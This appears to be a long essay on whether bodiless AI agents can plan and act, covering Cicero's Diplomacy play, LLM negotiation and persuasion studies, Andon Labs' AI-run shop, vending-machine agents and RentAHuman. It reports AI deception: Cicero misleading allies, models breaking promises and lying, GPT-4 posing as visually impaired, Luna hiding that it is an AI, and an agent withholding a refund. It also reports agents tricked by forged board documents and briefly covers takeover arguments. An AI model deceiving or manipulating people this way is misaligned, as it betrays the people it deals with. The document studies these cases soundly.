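Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. One player mentioned after a game that an account might be a bot, but nobody in the league identified Cicero as an AI.

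The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, since hurried people make similar ones. More importantly for long-range plans, they acknowledge that Cicero considered its conversations only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how they might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. It could not work out, for example, whether a broken promise would lose it an ally five turns later.

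### Did Cicero deceive its allies?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero had reached human level while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Peter Park and colleagues disputed the claim of honesty in a 2024 survey of AI deception, arguing that Cicero deceived its allies. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England there.

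Cicero's design is consistent with both descriptions. Its messages about the current turn usually matched the move it was planning when it wrote them. But it could change its plan after the next conversation, and nothing required it to tell an ally who was relying on the old one. When choosing a move, it gave very little weight to consistency with its earlier messages. Its stated intentions for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, who often betray one another in this game. The last filter also blocked honest messages that would have revealed an attack.

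"Honest" is therefore a fair description of how Cicero wrote most of its messages, but a misleading one of what an ally could expect. The planner misled other players strategically by withholding information that it predicted would hurt Cicero's position if shared, though it did not invent lies that it predicted would work. An ally who left a coast undefended because of an outdated promise would still lose it, as they would if the promise had been a deliberate lie.

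### Strong tactics and weak persuasion

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero won by talking. The researchers ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that some opponents were programs. Before each round of talks, the players entered their planned moves. The researchers counted it as persuasion when a player replaced a planned move with one suggested during the talks.

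Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it persuaded people with only 10.9% of its suggestions, while people persuaded one another with 21.1% of theirs. By the end of a game people had become good at identifying Cicero, and part of the gap may exist because they ignored suggestions they would have taken from a person.

Players suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected people, although it apparently broke commitments less often than people did. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Software that compared messages with orders found that Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to one another. Those rates are rough, since only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real. The players also admitted to lying more to Cicero, in about 5% of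 their messages to it, compared with 2% of their messages to people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Copies sending the most useful kind of message gained about 0.2 more supply centres than copies sending random messages from old games, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. This shows that Cicero did not need conversation to beat copies of itself. It is weaker evidence about games with people, because a friendly message might at least discourage a person from attacking.

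Cicero is therefore good evidence that a program without a body can predict people and exploit those predictions, but weaker evidence that such a program can change people's minds. Its skill also came mostly from a planning program that Meta built for this one game. The baker's program has no such planner for leases, so it has to rely on a general language model.

### General language models at the negotiating table

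By 2025, general models could play the full game without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave each model a written description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private diary. Each model then played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral, a small model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 did best. However, between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid.

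The models also often broke their promises. Among the four models that Duffy and colleagues checked, the average share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Moonshot's Kimi-K2. The models usually kept promises to stay neutral, which required little of them, but broke most promises to support another player's unit. Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes rather than deliberate betrayals, because the count included promises that a model failed to act on, and support orders were the kind that models most often got wrong.

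Much of the models' weakness came from passive play, which better instructions could reduce. Mistral-Small, a small model, ordered its units to stay put 59% of the time. After the researchers told it in increasingly forceful terms that holding still loses games, the figure fell to 24%. With the same instructions, Devstral won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. A model's first attempt may therefore understate what it can do, but a model that needs to be told to attack has not worked out that part of the strategy itself.

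Newer models can still get stuck. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2026 paper that presents a rival agent, describes a game in which GPT-5.4 held five supply centres for 13 phases in a row. It chose the same aim, securing the Balkans, at 14 of 15 steps, although it was making no progress. This was a single game, and the paper uses it to show the rival agent's advantages, but the mistake would be serious in any long plan because a planner has to notice when its plan is not working.

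The best direct comparison with people comes from a simpler game. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four players compete for 12 territories, each trying to capture two secretly assigned regions. Players could see only the territories they held or bordered. Once a turn, they could open a private negotiation of up to eight messages, but again nothing enforced the deals. Forty students and staff from the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games against three AI opponents each and won 41.5% of them. From the same starting positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% of its games against AI opponents. A mixed group of strong and weak models won 22%, slightly less than the 25% that four equal players would average.

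The two win rates come from separate sets of games, and the researchers did not recruit expert players. The result therefore shows only that the best model was about as good as an intelligent beginner at beating a mixture of models. Unlike in Cicero's games against itself, conversation clearly mattered. When the researchers barred an agent from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%.

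The models were more agreeable than the people. Gemini accepted the first proposal in about 80% of its deals, compared with 56% for people. The mixed group of models promised to send troops to an opponent about six times as often per deal as people did. O'Neill and colleagues then told agents from this group to bargain harder, which raised their win rate to 30.9%. Telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Even without that instruction, the mixed group had sent a deceptive message in 20% of negotiations and Gemini in 31%, judging by their private reasoning, although Gemini kept more of its agreements than people did.

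Training can also make models less compliant. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that before training on negotiation games, small models rejected offers in at most 3% of their actions. Afterward, they did so in about 14% of their actions in one game and 20% in a simulated job interview, usually giving a reason or making a counteroffer. A program that agrees too readily might accept £2,950 on the baker's behalf from a landlord who would have settled for £2,800.

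### Persuading people outside games

In Diplomacy, everyone expects manipulation and has a reason to resist it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied people who were not playing against their persuader. In the main experiments, members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

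The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
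|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters narrowed the gap but didn't close it after another eight hours of coaching with access to the AI that had beaten them. The AI normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

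Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims. Inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. A bodiless system can therefore gain this advantage by supplying more arguments than a person has time to type, without understanding the listener unusually well.

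The text format also removed any advantage a debater gets from a voice, a face or a handshake. People might do better in person, particularly in a negotiation, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this. In another experiment, they tested whether persuasion leads to action. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The money was real, though the amount was far smaller than five years' rent.

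Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that people had not asked for. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular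 government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest used the ordinary version, and some of that group had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers then asked about a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument had moved support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

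Part of the problem was that the chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But the rarity of mentions can't explain everything, because even among people whom the argument reached, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation, and people who encountered the argument more often did not change their minds more. A passing mention averaged about 54 words, roughly a quarter of what the open persuader wrote.

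The covert version wasn't entirely hidden from its users, either. They were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably have more effect but also get caught sooner. Velez and colleagues note that they deliberately kept their instructions mild and didn't train the model to be more persuasive, so a determined company might have more effect than they did.

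### Plans that depend on changing minds

Comparing 1 point with 21 exaggerates the lasting advantage of an open conversation, because the researchers measured the conversation's effect immediately afterwards. If it faded as much as the effects in the British experiments did, only about 3 of the 21 points would remain after several months. This estimate is rough because the countries and issues were different, but it suggests that a planner can't count on someone staying persuaded for months.

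A plan of this kind is most likely to work if the conversation comes just before a decision that is hard to reverse. The baker's lease fits this well. The landlord has a shop to let, so the program doesn't need tricks to get him to read its emails. If a good argument about the baker's finances persuades him on the day he signs, the lease will still bind him in autumn, even if he is less impressed by then. But he has more at stake than the participants in a survey, and he can ask the rival applicant for a better offer.

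Suppose the baker instead needed the whole neighbourhood to support a change in the planning rules, with a vote a year away. The program could write to thousands of people at once, which no canvasser can do, but most of them would have no reason to reply. Even people who already use chatbots rarely discuss politics with them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which elections and voting account for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. The program would have to find people willing to talk, talk to them again before the effect wore off, and avoid annoying them in the meantime. A shift of a point or two could still decide a close vote, but success would depend more on reaching people than on arguing well. For some purposes, a planner with a budget could avoid this difficulty by paying people to act, whatever they believed.

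## Andon Market: an AI agent runs a shop in San Francisco

In the spring of 2026 an AI agent called Luna hired people to paint, stock and staff a shop in San Francisco. The startup Andon Labs, which tests how AI systems behave when they run businesses, had signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow district. It gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April. METR measures time horizons on self-contained tasks, whereas whoever runs a shop has to keep it going for years while dealing with people who turn up late, change their minds and sometimes lie.

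### What Luna decided and what people did

Luna first had the premises decorated. It found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them when they had finished and left a review, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*. Luna also designed the brand, commissioned a mural, set the prices and opening hours, and chose stock such as books, candles and games. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) lists the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI among Luna's picks.

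Luna did not need anyone's approval for many of these decisions. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, gives examples from one week, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell artists' work on commission, and changes to the staff schedule. When a checkout tool broke, Luna reported it to "the Board" because Luna had no way to repair it.

Luna works through email, a phone line, the credit card and the shop's security cameras. It sees through the cameras and relies on staff for physical work, so it somewhat resembles the robots Brooks describes, whose "brains" sit in a distant rack of computers. Unlike a robot's arm, however, employees can misunderstand an instruction, refuse it or arrive late, so Luna has to manage them.

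Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes staff greeting customers and restocking the shelves. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay, since a program cannot sign a lease or an employment contract in its own name. The company says that, for now, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (Fortune, 2026).

The clearest sign of strategy came during hiring. Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always tell them it was an AI unless they asked. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna's explanation that saying so in the listing would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". A model's account of its own reasons is not always reliable, but this one fits what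 Luna did. If it is accurate, Luna predicted that knowing it was an AI would put applicants off and withheld the fact for that reason, much as the baker's program might withhold the £3,000 ceiling.

Other decisions were much worse. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares up for sale. It picked a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because a menu listed locations alphabetically. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email everyone to ask if anyone could come in.

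### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before it hired one of its employees. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna formally logged only six of those late arrivals. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article from The Decoder, the employee once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. The employee had also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

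Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. In The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company says it told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the rules and then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning. An Andon staff member then told Luna that the employee had already received warnings, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also reports. Luna went back through the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna thought a person should deliver the news in a conversation.

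The agent recommended the dismissal after two hints, one of which practically supplied the reason. Andon Labs announced in August that, as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, which is a generous description. The company disclosed the hints and replayed the case three times on each of seven models. Four models recommended dismissal every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. GPT-4o, an older model that Andon Labs tested separately, recommended it in 20% of its runs. Three runs per model are too few to rank the models precisely, but such different results show that the hints did not dictate the answer.

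Luna's first proposal, a written warning, was also more sensible than it sounded in the headlines. The handbook called for a written warning before any dismissal, so a manager who had just read it and did not know about the earlier warnings should have proposed one. Luna had let 17 late arrivals go by without checking its own rules or records, and that is the behavior that needs explaining.

Accounts of the dismissal disagree about which model Luna was using. The Star and TechFeed say it was Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web says it was Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published in December, shows a third name, Claude Fable 5.2, on the shop's tablet. Luna has evidently kept its shop, staff and email account through at least one change of model, which supports the view that a long-range plan belongs to the whole AI system. The weakness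 of this arrangement, as the forgotten handbook shows, is that stored text preserves a policy only if the system reads it when the policy applies.

### Sales and losses

The shop has made sales but no profit. Ynet News' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 in the first five months. A reporter from SFGate visited in September, and the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes the visit as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". An unlabeled button on the tablet in KQED's photograph shows $26,247.21. If that is the remaining balance, the shop had lost about another $35,000 by December, but it could equally be a sales figure.

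Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, blames the losses on Luna's leniency and poor business sense. The shop's costs may matter more. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* gives the rent as $7,500 a month. The hours on Andon Market's homepage add up to 56 a week, so one employee at, say, $20 an hour would cost about $4,900 a month. If the shop keeps half the price of each sale, it must sell about $25,000 of goods a month to cover rent and that wage, or roughly $100 for every hour it is open. Even an experienced shopkeeper might not sell that much in candles and board games. Without a similar shop run by a human to compare, we can't infer much from the losses about how well Luna plans.

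It is also unclear which costs the $100,000 had to cover. Five months of rent and one wage would cost about $62,000, not counting stock, but the balance fell by only $38,800. Either sales covered the difference or Andon Labs paid some of the bills from other funds.

Andon Labs also has an interest in publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as a marketing tool for the startup. In *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, the company promises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and a story about an AI boss firing someone advertises that. But Andon Labs also published the late arrivals, the hints and the lack of profit. The attention probably distorts the sales figures more than it distorts the company's reports. The *New York Times* put the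 shop on its front page in April, and some customers presumably came to see the AI rather than to shop.

### Vending machines

Petersson and Axel Backlund, the other founder, began with Vending-Bench, a simulation they introduced in 2025. A model receives $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It emails suppliers, sets prices and arranges restocking, while a formula determines what customers buy from factors such as price and weather. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. But every model had runs that failed. In one, a model acted as if it had closed the business, treated the continuing $2 fee as a crime, and tried to report it to the FBI.

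A harder version simulates a full year. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 on it in February 2026, partly through dishonesty, such as promising a customer a refund it didn't pay. Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Even so, Blockworks reports that the company concluded "Running vending machines is too easy for them now". It signed the lease in San Francisco.

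Real vending machines had gone less well. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs set up Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's office run by an agent called Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius could search the web and send emails, and Andon's staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. Anthropic's employees talked it into giving discounts and selling cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, for less than they cost. It also once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In the second phase, Claudius had newer models, customer records and inventory tools, and it expanded to New York and London. The Next Web reports that most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

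Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* exploited that naivety when Claudius ran a machine in their newsroom in late 2025. Futurism reports that they persuaded it to cut its prices to zero and order wine, a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as CEO, stopped the giveaway. A reporter then produced forged documents in which "the board" suspended Seymour's powers. Seymour resisted for a while but gave in, and everything became free again.

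| Business | Customers | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simulated | $500 | $2,218 on average |
| Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | Simulated | $500 | about $8,000 on average |
| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic staff | about $1,000 | under $800 |
| Newsroom machine | Reporters | about $1,000 | about $1,000 in debt |
| Andon Market, first five months | The public | $100,000 | $61,200 |

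The businesses differ in their costs and models, so the table is not a controlled comparison. Still, the agents made money from simulated customers whose purchases followed a formula, and lost money with customers who could talk. A simulated customer won't buy an overpriced drink, but it doesn't negotiate the price.

### Memory, manipulation and initiative

The simplest explanation for the 17 late arrivals is that Luna forgot the handbook. It had the handbook in storage and could find it when told to look, but failed to retrieve it unprompted. Luna had also forgotten the earlier warnings, which explains why it first proposed another. If forgetting were the whole explanation, Andon Labs could easily fix the problem by inserting the handbook at the start of every session.

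But a manager should be able to see that being late for three shifts in four is a problem without consulting a handbook. The Vending-Bench results also suggest that memory is not the only weakness. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a model broke down and when its working text filled up and older material began to drop out. Some runs went wrong because the model misread its situation, for instance by treating an order as delivered when it had not arrived.

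Openness to manipulation explains the newsroom agents' behavior much better than forgetting does. The agents knew they were supposed to make money, and Seymour even said so, but they could not tell a real instruction from a forged one. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a subtler case. A customer called "Mark" persuaded an agent to include his trust score and business score in every message. He then asked to buy credit for future purchases, and the agent agreed to what amounted to a loan on terrible terms. It seemed more concerned with the scores than with profit.

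People can benefit from these agents' willingness to agree without setting out to deceive them. After the dismissal, Luna looked for a replacement and found a candidate who had changed jobs often. Andon Labs replayed this decision 21 times across its seven models, and the models recommended hiring every time, treating the job changes as broad experience. When the company described what the previous employee had done, the models recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the candidate a paid trial shift and recommended hiring again, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. The candidate may have been honest. Andon Labs then made one confirmed reference a condition of the job. This fixed rule provided a check that the model's judgement had not, much as Kambhampati wanted his plan checkers to do.

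The same agreeableness affected the rest of the staff. Luna and Mona, the agent that manages Andon's café in Stockholm, approved all 26 leave requests they received. When an employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car, Luna agreed, apparently in breach of California labour law. LobsterBlog quotes Luna as later saying it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one". This tendency comes from training and varies between models. In Andon's tests, when the interests of staff and the business conflicted, GLM 5.2 sided with the employees 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time.

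Neither forgetfulness nor agreeableness fully explains why Luna never reviewed the employee's record until Andon Labs suggested it. A language model acts only when a message or a timer triggers it. A text from an employee who is running late prompts a reply, but nobody had asked Luna for a summary of the month. Luna did take some initiative, ordering seafood and changing schedules without being told to. The Next Web therefore goes too far in claiming that every important decision followed a human prompt, unless the original instruction to open a shop counts as the prompt. Luna seems to lack initiative mainly when a problem builds up slowly and no single event requires a decision.

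Andon's replays cannot cleanly separate these causes, because the models were answering a question that already hinted at dismissal. A better test would give one copy of Luna the handbook and the full attendance record with no hint, give another the hint without the handbook, and see which raised the problem. If the first copy didn't, better memory alone would not be enough to make Luna raise it.

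One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". Others called the arrangement "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynet News. Petersson worries less about lenient AI managers than about the models that will replace them, because companies are training models to follow goals more ruthlessly. The unpaid refund in Vending-Bench suggests that a model can already act ruthlessly when a test rewards only profit.

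### Would a body have helped?

A robot behind the counter would have seen the employee come in late, but Luna already had that information and had logged some of it. A robot with the same memory would also have lost the handbook. A human manager who has stood outside a locked shop for an hour may remember it without a note, as someone influenced by Dreyfus might point out, but a weekly attendance report would serve the same purpose for Luna and take almost no effort.

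Claudius and Seymour needed a reliable way to find out who had authority over them. An agent without a body can check a document by emailing an address it already trusts, and having a body doesn't always protect people from con artists. Still, meeting people face to face might make some tricks harder. A manager in the newsroom could have noticed the reporters laughing, or walked over to ask a real board member about the documents.

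The case for needing a body is stronger for initiative. A shopkeeper whose own rent depended on the business would have worried long before losing 39% of the money. Kadambi and colleagues argue that AI systems lack this kind of internal pressure, and Luna seems a good example. Yet software can create that pressure without a body, for instance by starting a review whenever the balance falls by another $5,000.

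The lack of a body most obviously hurts Andon's agents when they need physical knowledge. In its first week of ordering for the Stockholm café, Mona bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of what followed. Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. Anyone standing in the kitchen would have noticed that there was no stove, but Mona could also have learned this from a list of the equipment. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

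Having an employee physically present at Andon Market sometimes made no difference. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, two doctors from a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs there. Customers order by talking to Luna, the AI agent, on a blue telephone, but Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could have handed over the mugs but had no authority to accept cash, a card or an online payment. The doctors spent about two weeks emailing Luna about failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

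## RentAHuman: can an agent without hands get physical work done?

The baker's program might win the lease by email, but somebody then has to carry in an oven. A different objection to bodiless strategists grants that software can plan as well as any person, but holds that its plans would achieve little because it can't do the physical work itself.

### Hawking's cat

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, argues that an AI system on a server would at first have to talk to people to get what it wanted. Cegłowski compares its position to that of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking could study the cat and think of ways to tempt it, but if it didn't want to go in, he couldn't make it, although he was far more intelligent than the cat. Cegłowski adds that a mind far more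 intelligent than ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

He adds that Einstein had a working body but would still have had to use force on an unwilling cat, and his intelligence would have been little help. Even organised groups can fail against less intelligent animals. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill the emus that were troubling farmers, but the emus scattered and survived.

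In the first example, Hawking didn't need to persuade the cat, because he could have asked a nurse or assistant to pick it up. People, unlike cats, can understand an offer of $25, and a planner on the internet can make that offer to millions of them and needs only one to accept. The comparison also understates how much information a language model has about those it is trying to persuade. People have written about their own motives at great length, and the persuasion experiments suggest that models can use this writing.

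In telling the emu story, Cegłowski leaves out what happened after the soldiers gave up. Paying many people to do small jobs worked better than the army had. The authorities relied on a bounty for dead birds, and people claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

Part of the objection still holds. Hawking's nurse could have refused to hurt the cat, and if everyone around him had refused, he would have had no way to do it. A planner that works only through requests can do only what enough people will agree to do. What they will agree to depends on how much it can pay and how much they know about the plan's purpose.

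### A fortune made in writing

The blogger Scott Alexander had argued the opposite in a 2015 essay, "No Physical Substrate, No Problem". One of his examples was Bitcoin's founder, known only as Satoshi Nakamoto, who gained a fortune and a following through writing and code. Nobody who joined the project needed to meet Nakamoto or even know whether the name belonged to one person. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) similarly describes a superintelligent system that might gain control of the world's computers and resources partly by manipulating people.

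Nakamoto is a better comparison than Hawking's cat, since Nakamoto's case involves people and money. Bitcoin also had large physical effects. Companies around the world built warehouses full of computers to earn bitcoins, without Nakamoto hiring any of them.

But Nakamoto didn't direct any of them either. The builders followed the software's rewards and decided where to build and how much electricity to buy. Designing a reward that millions of strangers will chase can have a large effect on the world, but it gives the designer little control over the result. Nakamoto also seems never to have spent most of the fortune, so we can't tell from this case how much physical work an anonymous owner could have ordered with it. It is also a single case, chosen because it succeeded. Thousands of people have since launched cryptocurrencies that failed, even though most of them could act in person and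 had friends to help.

### Truth Terminal and its keeper

In 2024, an AI account came close to repeating Nakamoto's success. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand artist and researcher, trained a language model further on material that included his own conversations with chatbots, and gave it an X account called Truth Terminal. It posted jokes, philosophy and a mock religion based on an obscene internet picture. In July, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October, an unknown person created a cryptocurrency named after the mock religion, and Truth Terminal promoted it. The currency's total value passed $1 billion in November, and coins that strangers had sent to the account's wallet were worth millions of dollars on paper.

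Software wrote the words that attracted this money, which supports Alexander. But Ayrey chose the training material, decided which of the model's draft posts to publish, and controlled the wallet, and someone else thought of creating the coin. The fortune therefore came from the model's strange jokes, Ayrey's skill in choosing among them, and speculators' money, none of which required the model to plan to get rich. An account that published every draft might have lost its audience or been removed from X, but nobody tested this.

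### From TaskRabbit to RentAHuman

In the best-known early case of an AI system recruiting a worker, the system had a lot of help from people. In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, and it answered that it had a vision impairment. The researchers had suggested TaskRabbit, operated the website for the model, and prompted it to reason out loud. The strategic part was the excuse, which the model came up with itself after reasoning that it should not reveal what it was.

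An agent no longer needs a researcher to operate a freelance website for it. Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The site resembles other freelance marketplaces, but software can use it directly. An agent connects through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give language models access to outside tools.

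According to RentAHuman's homepage, the client states the task, the place and the proof it wants, then picks a worker or lets an agent do so. The site holds the payment in escrow until the client has checked the proof and approved the work. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* adds that an agent can pay from its own digital wallet, and that typical jobs include collecting packages, attending meetings and checking conditions on site.

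This last kind of job would solve one of the baker's problems. The program can't smell the cellar, but it can pay someone nearby to go down and write back that it smells of mushrooms. It would then know about the damp from someone else's description, much as Madeleine knew about chairs.

### Who posts the jobs

For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), Iman YeckehZaare of MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence collected every listing that searches of RentAHuman returned on 31 May 2026. YeckehZaare excluded advertisements and other posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything, which left 779 tasks. Of these, 676 were labelled as posted by a human, 72 as posted by an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". One of the 72 came from a similar site, Human Pages.

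The labels can't show how many tasks agents posted, because users or the platform assign them and nothing in the public data verifies them. They can also be misleading. For an earlier count, in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded 303 listings on 20 February. The site's records showed that 99 had arrived through the API or MCP, yet all 99 were labelled as posted by a "human".

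Agents did not necessarily write those 99, either, because a person can post through an API or tell an agent exactly what to post. One MCP account, which used the name "Claude" among others, posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. That is too fast for someone typing each one by hand, but a person with a prepared list and a short script could do it. The 99 would also exclude posts by an agent that controls an ordinary web browser, because it looks like a human user.

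The 72 agent-labelled listings in May appeared under only 20 names, and one name accounted for 36 of them. Liteplo told El País that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings (Pérez Colomé, *Hire a human*, 2026). JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) likewise describes the typical agent on the site as working for a company or a developer. On this evidence, RentAHuman mostly lets people hire other people, sometimes with software relaying the request. The site shows that an agent can reach people to do physical work, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent decides for itself that it needs them.

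### A sign in Budapest and a walk in Porto

The jobs are small. In October, someone earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The sign was not quite true, since the client was the artist Peter Weiler, who wanted to try the platform. Pérez Colomé also found a listing, with no stated reason, that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, and someone did it.

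Some of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected look more like the work of agents. One was for delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the location recorded in the file. A third offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, including the positions of screws and camera holes. The poster explained, "I need a body," and the listing received 31 applications. In a series of other listings, the poster asked workers to phone an organisation and submit the answers to an address where a program would collect them, so the poster may never have intended a person to read the results.

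Much of the work doesn't need a body, since only 48.5% of the tasks in May involved acting in the physical world. The share was 75% among agent-labelled tasks and 44.7% among human-labelled ones, which would make sense if agents mainly pay for work they can't do themselves. But YeckehZaare treats this kind of difference only as something to test again, because the agent-labelled tasks came from so few posters.

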